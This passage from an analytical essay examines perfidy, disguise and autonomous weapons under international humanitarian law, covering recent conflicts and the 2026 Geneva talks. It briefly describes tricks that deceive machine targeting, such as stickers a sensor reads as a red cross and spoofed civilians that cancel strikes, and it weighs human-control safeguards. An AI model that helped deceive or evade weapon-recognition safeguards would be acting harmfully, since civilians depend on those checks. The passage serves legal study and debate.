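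Whether a false surrender violates Article 37 depends on its result as well as on whom it deceives. Suppose a soldier raises his hands to a drone, its operator holds fire, and the soldier shoots the drone down. He has not violated the article, because he deceived a person but harmed only an object. He would have violated it if he had used the pause to shoot soldiers coming to collect him. If the drone in that second case had no operator, the two readings of the article would give different answers unless the gesture also deceived the soldiers. Article 38 does not apply to raising empty hands, though it would apply if he had shown a white flag.

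Painting a red cross on an ammunition truck breaches Article 38 whether a person or a machine sees it. A sticker that looks like random dots to people but like a red cross to a sensor may not breach it, because the sticker does not display the emblem in any ordinary sense. Price would extend the rule to images designed to look like an emblem to a machine. That is simpler than redefining confidence, but it would not cover the farmer's walk or the raised hands.

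Kwik describes a related trick that causes software to detect dozens of nonexistent civilians on a roof and cancel an attack as disproportionate. He is inclined to think this is not unlawful human shielding, because it puts no real civilians in danger.

### How abuse wears out a sign

A false surrender harms people other than its immediate victims, because the next soldier who sees raised hands has less reason to believe them. The earlier formula for minimising expected harm, rewritten with two costs, shows how quickly this can happen. Let *q* be the share of people making a surrender gesture who are feigning and will attack, *H* the cost of wrongly killing a protected person, and *T* the cost of sparing a feigning attacker. A commander who cared only about minimising the total cost would stop sparing people once

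*q* > *H*/(*H* + *T*)

If *H* is 1 and *T* is 4, the threshold is 20%. These are the costs for 100 people who raise their hands.

| Genuine | Feigning | Cost of sparing all | Cost of shooting all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 70 | 30 | 120 | 70 |

A minority of cheats can therefore make the sign useless for everyone. If 400 soldiers surrender sincerely in a month, 100 feigners bring the commander to the threshold. If half of the sincere soldiers then fight on because surrender seems too dangerous, 50 feigners are enough. Soldiers on the feigners' own side can no longer surrender safely. But self-interest alone will not prevent the abuse, because the unit that cheats first benefits while most of the harm falls on others.

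Software could make perfidy spread faster. As White and colleagues note, the number of people willing to commit perfidy limits how often it happens, but an army can copy a successful trick across a fleet of machines. Weapons with the same software may also make the same mistake.

The commander may not lawfully act on this calculation. Under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations towards civilians. Article 41 separately protects surrendering soldiers, and Article 40 forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors. In the last row of the table, a commander who followed the calculation would kill 70 people who had surrendered honestly because 30 others had not, but those 70 keep their protection despite their comrades' crimes.

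Soldiers may still protect themselves by staying behind cover, telling people to lie down, searching them one at a time and shooting anyone who reaches for a weapon. They can also treat past deceptions as evidence when judging a particular person. But even if 30% of those who raise their hands are feigning, any one of them is probably protected, so a soldier who knew nothing else could not reasonably believe that a given person was a lawful target. If 95% were feigning, he might reasonably disbelieve a sincere surrender. The ban on perfidy exists partly to prevent that situation, because the rule protecting people who surrender works only if soldiers can recognise them.

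### Soldiers in civilian clothes in Ukraine

Ukrainian units have repeatedly accused Russian soldiers of fighting in civilian clothes. On 12 January 2025, the 28th Mechanized Brigade posted aerial footage from Toretsk that it said showed disguised infantrymen. The Kyiv Independent could not verify the footage.

The Conflict Intelligence Team, which analyses published footage of the war, provides better evidence that disguise took place. In a September 2025 dispatch on Kupiansk, the Conflict Intelligence Team (2025) warned that most of the video was too poor to distinguish dark civilian clothes from camouflage, but found people in light civilian clothes in one clip. The following month it described an intercepted feed from a Russian drone in Pokrovsk, which showed an operator in civilian clothes catching the drone as it returned to a half-ruined building. It added that Russian assault troops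 had recently often changed into civilian clothes to be less noticeable.

Neither video establishes perfidy. As the Conflict Intelligence Team says, wearing civilian clothes to infiltrate a town or gather information is not perfidy unless the soldier uses the disguise for a surprise attack. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian soldiers fighting disguised as civilians in Pokrovsk, Ukraine's military says* (2025) overstates the law by treating any change into civilian clothing as a war crime.

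A Ukrainian drone battalion commander in the 68th Jaeger Brigade, code-named "Lyutyi", alleged that Russian soldiers disguised as civilians approached Ukrainian positions and attacked mortar crews and drone pilots, according to Espreso's *Russian troops in civilian clothes targeting Ukrainian positions in Pokrovsk* (2025). The Kyiv Independent's report three weeks later relies on an officer of the same brigade with the same code name, so the two articles are probably not independent evidence. If soldiers pretended to be civilians to get close and then killed Ukrainian troops, they committed perfidy. Proving it would take evidence of a particular attack, its victims and the part the disguise played. The allegations come from one side in the war, which has an interest in making them.

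Fighters who dress as civilians can endanger real civilians whether or not the disguise meets the legal definition of perfidy. Forces News' *Perfidy in Pokrovsk* quotes a Ukrainian officer who said that his side could not fire on civilians, but that people in civilian clothes sometimes joined gunfights. In June 2026, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reported in *Уже почали соромитись своєї форми* ("They have already begun to be ashamed of their uniform") that Russian soldiers in occupied Donetsk were dressing as civilians to avoid drone strikes. That is evasion, not perfidy, but a drone operator who knows about it has less reason to assume that someone in civilian clothes there is a civilian.

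### The plane over the Caribbean

The other allegation concerns the first American attack on a suspected drug boat, on 2 September 2025. In January 2026, Charlie Savage, Eric Schmitt and colleagues reported in *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane* that the aircraft had civilian-style paint, no military markings and weapons hidden inside its fuselage. Their sources were officials briefed on the attack. The plane flew low enough for the boat's crew to see it, and they turned back towards Venezuela before the first strike. The plane's transponder was broadcasting a military tail number, but the people on the boat probably had no equipment to receive it.

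Officials denied any intention to deceive but did not dispute the plane's appearance. They told CBS News that the military had used the plane because the operation came together quickly. One official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it already had its civilian paint and that nobody had repainted it for the strike. A Pentagon spokesperson said every aircraft goes through a procurement process to ensure it complies with the law.

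Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force major general and military lawyer, told Savage and colleagues that the attack was a war crime if the disguise had tricked the crew into not fleeing or surrendering. Lawfire's *Perfidious planes?* (2026), published on a Duke University site, argues in reply that a civilian appearance is not perfidy without specific intent to betray the crew's confidence in legal protection. It cites an earlier *New York Times* report that those aboard had spotted a military aircraft following them, which would mean the paint had not deceived them. It also argues that someone planning such a deception would not broadcast a military identity.

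Just Security also doubts that the attack was perfidious, because American forces could easily have sunk the boat without a disguise. It adds that the intended target may have been the drugs, not the crew. The second argument is weaker because the administration describes the people on such boats as combatants.

On the public evidence, perfidy looks unproven, but Lawfire goes too far in saying that there is no evidence of intent. The Inquirer's sources said that the Air Force keeps such planes for when its usual grey paint would be a disadvantage, which suggests a general purpose of concealment. The boat's turn towards Venezuela suggests that its crew felt threatened, but two survivors of the first strike later appeared to wave at the plane. They may have been surrendering, or may not have realised that it had attacked them.

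Perfidy is also an offence only in an armed conflict. Just Security argues that there was none, and that the attack was therefore an unlawful killing whatever the plane looked like. The paint matters legally because the administration claims to be at war. If that claim were correct, the attack might also have broken a separate rule that only military aircraft may carry out attacks, because many states require such aircraft to bear military markings. Experts disagree about whether that rule applies outside wars between states.

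Disguising a military plane as a civilian one can endanger other civilian aircraft whether the disguise is perfidy or a lawful ruse. Michael Meier, a former US Army expert on the law of war, told CBS News that an enemy who sees a civilian-looking plane launch a missile may have reason to treat other civilian planes as hostile. According to the US Navy's manual, quoted in The Independent's *Plane used in Venezuela boat strike ‘painted to look like civilian aircraft’*, attacking while posing as a civilian "puts all civilians at hazard".

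## How much of this judgement can be left to a machine?

An autonomous weapon selects the particular person or object it strikes, and nobody checks the selection before it fires. Governments and lawyers disagree about how much of the legal judgement a machine may make in this way, especially for weapons aimed at people.

### The case for strict limits

The ICRC argues that the law of war is addressed to human beings. States and armed groups are abstractions, so people have to apply the rules, and Article 57 refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person must determine whether an attack is lawful and answer for that decision.

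The ICRC doubts that a target profile can capture the status, conduct, intent and causality that may determine whether an attack on a person is lawful, or every sign that someone is wounded or surrendering. If an army sent a swarm of weapons against a trench and they missed such signs, they might keep striking until nobody was left alive. That could violate the ban on fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

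Objects can raise similar difficulties. Under IHL, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, use or purpose. A tank is one by nature. A hotel can become one by use while troops are staying in it, and a bridge by purpose if the enemy is about to cross it. An attacker who relies on purpose must infer what the enemy intends. The ICRC would therefore let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time of the strike.

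The ICRC wants a treaty that contains this restriction and bans autonomous weapons aimed at people. The treaty would also ban weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, which could include weapons that keep learning after activation. It would limit the area, duration and number of strikes for other autonomous weapons, keep them away from civilians, and require human supervisors who could switch them off in time.

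Landmines are the main precedent. States restricted them in 1980, and in 1996 added requirements such as fences, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stays active. Most states decided that this was not enough for mines triggered by a person's presence and banned those in 1997, while anti-vehicle mines stayed lawful. The comparison with drones is only partly convincing, because a mine cannot examine the person who steps on it and may lie in the ground for decades. A drone could have good cameras and return after an hour, but better cameras would not show why someone was digging.

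### The case for machines that outdo soldiers

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines could in time follow the law better than soldiers do, even without being perfect. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

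A robot also has no life to protect, so an army could program it to hold fire even when that puts it at risk. Suppose a man walking towards a checkpoint is either a civilian or a bomber who will kill one soldier. If the commander counts the two deaths equally, shooting minimises expected harm once the man is more than 50% likely to be a bomber. If the bomber would destroy a robot instead of killing a soldier, and losing the robot is a twentieth as bad as killing a civilian, the threshold rises to about 95%.

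Most of this benefit comes from removing the soldier, and a remote-controlled robot would provide it too. The benefit is smaller when the suspect is laying a bomb on a road, because the bomb threatens the next patrol more than it threatens the robot.

Arkin added that robots would not shoot out of fear or anger, or force new information to fit prior expectations. He linked that last error to the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Observers in Uruzgan and Kabul made similar errors. Software has no pride or fear, but its training can give it a bias that is just as hard to correct. If most of its training examples of people digging at night are bomb-layers, it will tend to classify a farmer digging at night as one too.

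Arkin's design included an "ethical governor", a program that would check each proposed attack against a set of rules and block any that broke one. Such a program can enforce a rule against shooting civilians only if it has reliable information about who is a civilian. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin supported a moratorium until machines could meet the required standard. He proposed using autonomous weapons only alongside soldiers, for specialised missions in intense wars between states, and not in counterinsurgencies, where they would be more likely to meet civilians. His case for these weapons therefore does not yet cover the conflicts in which attackers depend most on behaviour to identify targets.

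The United States has argued more broadly that autonomy could protect civilians. Its 2018 paper for the UN talks, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gave examples including munitions that disarm themselves, software that makes commanders more aware of civilians, and weapons that find and hit their targets more accurately. The paper also suggested that technology could reduce the need to fire back immediately in self-defence. In 2023 the United States and several allies proposed articles that would prohibit autonomous weapons incapable of lawful use but would not ban those aimed at people.

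More accurate guidance can keep a missile aimed at a lawful target from hitting the house next door, but it also makes a missile more likely to hit a farmer whom the army has mistaken for a bomb-layer. Extra time could help the farmer, as it helped the two children in Afghanistan whom a helicopter crew recognised from a different angle. Whether autonomy improves distinction therefore depends on what the army uses it for. The American paper's strongest examples concern aiming, warning and waiting, none of which requires a weapon to decide by itself who is a fighter.

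### What a weapon would have to verify

Sari, a law professor at Exeter, shows that armed forces choose a target in many steps, though both sides tend to speak of it as a single act. Under NATO's procedure for planned attacks, staff find a possible target, collect intelligence on it, check how reliable the intelligence is and decide whether an attack would be lawful. A commander then approves the target. All these steps concern the target as described in a file, and may happen weeks before the attack. Someone confirms only at the end that the person or object in view is a lawful target and is the one in the file.

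Diplomats at the UN talks have used "identify" to mean at least five different things, from detecting an object with a sensor to deciding its legal status. An American paper from September 2025 came close to the narrowest meaning when it said that such weapons need cameras or radar to detect possible targets. Two governments can therefore agree that a machine may identify targets but mean different things by it.

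When a weapon finds its own targets, people and the weapon share Sari's four verification tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, legal characterisation, and individuation (singling out the actual target).

One of his examples is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and searches for radar signals. It compares any signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Before launch, its users decide that hostile radars are military objectives and set how close a match must be. The Harpy then collects the signals, assesses the match and selects a particular radar. There is little room for legal error because the Harpy recognises a radar by the signal that puts the radar in the target category.

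His other example is loosely based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with software that recognises targets. Normally, someone assigns each bomb a target before release. Sari imagines a version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and artillery, ranks what it finds and chooses which to strike. It would recognise them by visual features learned from examples. These features are only proxies for the facts that make a vehicle a military objective. The bomb would also have to keep track of the chosen vehicle until the strike. If it adjusted its own target profiles as it learned, it might start to change the legal category that its users had approved.

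Both of Sari's examples are aimed at objects. The last column of this table applies his four tasks to a hypothetical drone that looks for people laying bombs.

| Task | Harpy | Weapon based on the SPICE-250 | Drone looking for bomb-layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Detects radar signals | Detects vehicles with a camera | Detects people digging |
| Assessing reliability | Compares each signal with a library | Scores the match with learned features | Scores the resemblance to earlier film of bomb-laying |
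| Legal characterisation | Users settle it before launch | Users settle it before launch | Depends on what this person is burying and why |
| Individuation | Settles on one radar | Settles on one vehicle and tracks it | Must follow one person until the strike |

Before launch, the drone's users could decide that anyone who buries a bomb to attack a patrol is a lawful target, but that only restates the law and doesn't establish whether digging they have yet to see is bomb-laying. With the Harpy, the legal question is already settled when the hunt begins, and the weapon only has to find a radar. The drone would have to settle part of the legal question itself, based on a resemblance between one man's movements and other people's.

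### Can the user finish checking before launch?

The ICRC says that the user must finish the legal assessment for every possible strike by the time they activate the weapon. On its view, each strike is an attack that begins at activation, and people must make the assessment then or earlier because they cannot intervene afterwards. The ICRC compares activation to laying a mine, because several rules that protect people during attacks already apply when soldiers lay one.

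Sari replies that nobody can complete verification at that point. Article 57 requires an attacker to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and drafts of the rule dating back to 1958 use similar wording. A user can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the vehicle a sensor has just detected is a rocket launcher or a lorry. When the user activates the weapon, there is no particular vehicle to check. The duty therefore continues after launch, and the weapon has to carry out part of it.

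Sari thinks this leaves the ICRC with a dilemma. If the law reserves every part of verification for people, no autonomous weapon can comply, because such a weapon always picks out its individual target after it is activated. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. The alternative is to let machines make some legal assessments. Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that forbids this, because it sets out what those who plan an attack must do but doesn't specify which instruments they may use. The planners remain responsible for the result, even when a machine makes some of the assessments.

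The same problem affects proportionality. Nobody can compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage until the target and its surroundings are known. Sari describes three ways to deal with this. The weapon could send what it detects to a person, which takes time. It could make the comparison itself, which almost all lawyers think AI cannot yet do. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would make it safer but much less useful.

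The ICRC's possible answer to the dilemma is that a user need not know which warship will trigger a strike if every object that could trigger it is an enemy warship. In a patch of sea without merchant ships, one judgement covers every ship there. Sari's objection still has some force, because the user is predicting that no fishing boat will come along, but there is less to predict when the area is smaller and the search is shorter. The two views differ most where targets are hard to foresee, as they are when the targets are people.

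Sari also thinks that a weapon can apply the presumption of civilian status by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. Somebody would have to choose that level, but countries describe the required certainty differently. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty, and the United Kingdom presumes that people are civilians only when there is "substantial doubt". Norway's standard could become a threshold just above 50%, but the other phrases do not translate into numbers. And a program's confidence score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if tests on similar people, in similar places, have shown that it does.

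In practice, the two positions may often lead to the same result. Sari would let a machine do all the verification only if it met the required standard of certainty and its military benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians. If people could feasibly do the work more reliably, the attacker would have to involve them. The ICRC similarly says that an attacker may have to choose a weapon that lets someone intervene, if such a weapon is available. Nobody has shown that a machine can tell bomb-layers from farmers well enough to meet Sari's condition, so for now, either view would require an army to put a person in charge of the drone if it could.

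### What each restriction would prevent

Suppose an army wants a drone to patrol 40 kilometres of road and attack bomb-layers without human approval. On an average night, 200 people dig beside the road, and two of them are laying bombs. The drone's target profile matches 90% of bomb-layers and 5% of the other diggers. The table uses these invented figures to show the average number of people the drone would strike per night under different limits.

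| Limit on the drone | Bomb-layers struck | Other people struck | Share who are bomb-layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| It patrols a typical tenth of the road | 0.18 | 0.99 | 15% |
| It patrols the whole road after all but four of the other diggers have left | 1.8 | 0.2 | 90% |

Patrolling a shorter stretch reduces the number of people the drone kills by mistake, but not the proportion of its victims who are innocent. Limiting how long it patrols has much the same effect, unless the army knows when bomb-layers usually come. A time limit also reduces the risk that circumstances will change between activation and strike.

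Keeping the drone away from civilians, as the ICRC asks, helps far more, but in this example the drone still kills someone by mistake about once every five nights. The army also has to know that the civilians have gone. Civilians who ignore an order to leave, or cannot obey it, keep their protection, and a commander who assumes that only fighters remain may be most likely to misjudge the old and the sick.

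A ban on target profiles of people would ground the drone. This is the only limit that removes the problem that digging is ambiguous, but it puts the army at a disadvantage, because an enemy can jam the radio link to a drone that needs a human operator, while an autonomous one can carry on. If bombs on that road are killing soldiers or villagers every week, the ban may also lead to more deaths. The case for the ban depends on the judgement that the drone's mistakes would be worse, or that an army could stop the bomb-layers in other ways, such as patrols and piloted drones.

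Requiring a person to confirm each strike would be a weaker restriction. It would help if that person could notice an irrigation trench or telephone someone in the village, but would achieve little if they had only 20 seconds and the same data the software had already used, as Lavender's reviewers did. At least the drone would do nothing if the enemy jammed the link, because it could not receive confirmation.

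Human confirmation of a target can also take a weapon outside the proposed rules. The draft text of June 2026 excluded systems whose users determine "the specific target or group of targets". Some delegations feared that a weapon could avoid the definition if a person merely rubber-stamped the machine's choices. Sari would address this by reading "select" broadly, so that the definition depends on which tasks people actually perform. That would still leave out most decision-support software, because it does not fire anything. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore ban autonomous drones without stopping an army from sending piloted drones after everyone on a computer-generated list.

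### Machines that look for reasons to hold fire

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed a more modest use of AI in *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons* (2021). People would still choose the target. The software would only look for signs of protection, such as a red cross or someone surrendering, and call off the attack if it found one.

A check of this kind could prevent some terrible mistakes. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a building held by the Taliban, although the charity had given American forces its coordinates. A weapon that compared its aim point with a list of hospitals could have blocked the attack, even if its camera could not detect a red cross in the dark.

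The proposal helps much less with people who have no protected sign. A farmer beside a road wears no emblem and is not surrendering, so the software would find no reason to stop the attack. That would not be evidence that he is a lawful target. The law requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt, whereas this software would intervene only if it found a reason for protection. A crew that treated a lack of intervention as approval would be reversing that presumption. Enemies could also fake the signs, although a successful fake would usually result in a missed attack.

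Cryptography could make some signs much harder to fake. The ICRC has been developing a digital emblem, an electronic counterpart of the red cross to mark the computer systems of medical services and certain humanitarian organisations. In a design by researchers at ETH Zurich, a hospital signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, which governments or other authorities confirm belongs to a real hospital. A forger who can copy a picture of a red cross still cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key. The designers also wanted attackers to be able to check for an emblem without revealing themselves, since few would check if doing so warned their target.

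The emblem lets others verify an identity instead of inferring it from appearance. It does not prove that a hospital is behaving properly, because someone with a genuine key could misuse it. Governments and armed groups may also refuse to trust each other's authorities. Its greatest limitation is that it marks computer systems, not people, and the law reserves such emblems for a small part of the civilian population. An army could in theory give every villager a similar electronic pass, but the villagers would then have to carry a device that could reveal their location, and soldiers might start to regard anyone without one as an enemy.

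### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. By 5 June 2026 a group of government experts had a draft that required human judgement and control over these weapons, but not constant direct control. It also called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari finds this phrase ambiguous, because it could mean that a person must make every legal assessment or only that a person must be accountable for it.

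The draft report that followed in July did not ban weapons aimed at people, and it dropped the December 2025 draft's restriction to objects that are military by nature. In August the ICRC proposed restoring the restriction and banning weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any other weapon whose target profile represents people. The ICRC feared that police forces might use such weapons and that armed groups might obtain them. Both proposals matter for the man by the road, because with only the ban, an army could give its drone a profile of his pickup truck instead.

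The ICRC still urged states to accept the rest of the draft as a basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027, but the text became weaker in September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that the US and Russia forced the removal of key safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, adds that their diplomats revised the text in the last 15 hours of the session and deleted a requirement that AI weapons be "predictable and reliable", which the ICRC had called essential a month earlier. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the final report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

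Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the convention's Review Conference to open those negotiations in November. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives Stop Killer Robots' count halfway through the week. That majority was not enough because the convention decides by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". By half past three on Saturday morning, diplomats had replaced it with "elaborate" and dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but other accounts agree about the outcome.

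According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), countries agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the rules they propose could be legally binding or optional. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a statement quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Campaigners called the mandate watered down. The talks will continue, but Russia and the United States can still veto any outcome.

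Løvold concludes that states which want a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Some countries banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997, after talks under the same convention had produced only restrictions. A treaty made this way would probably not bind the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States never joined the mine ban either, but the ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since states adopted it.
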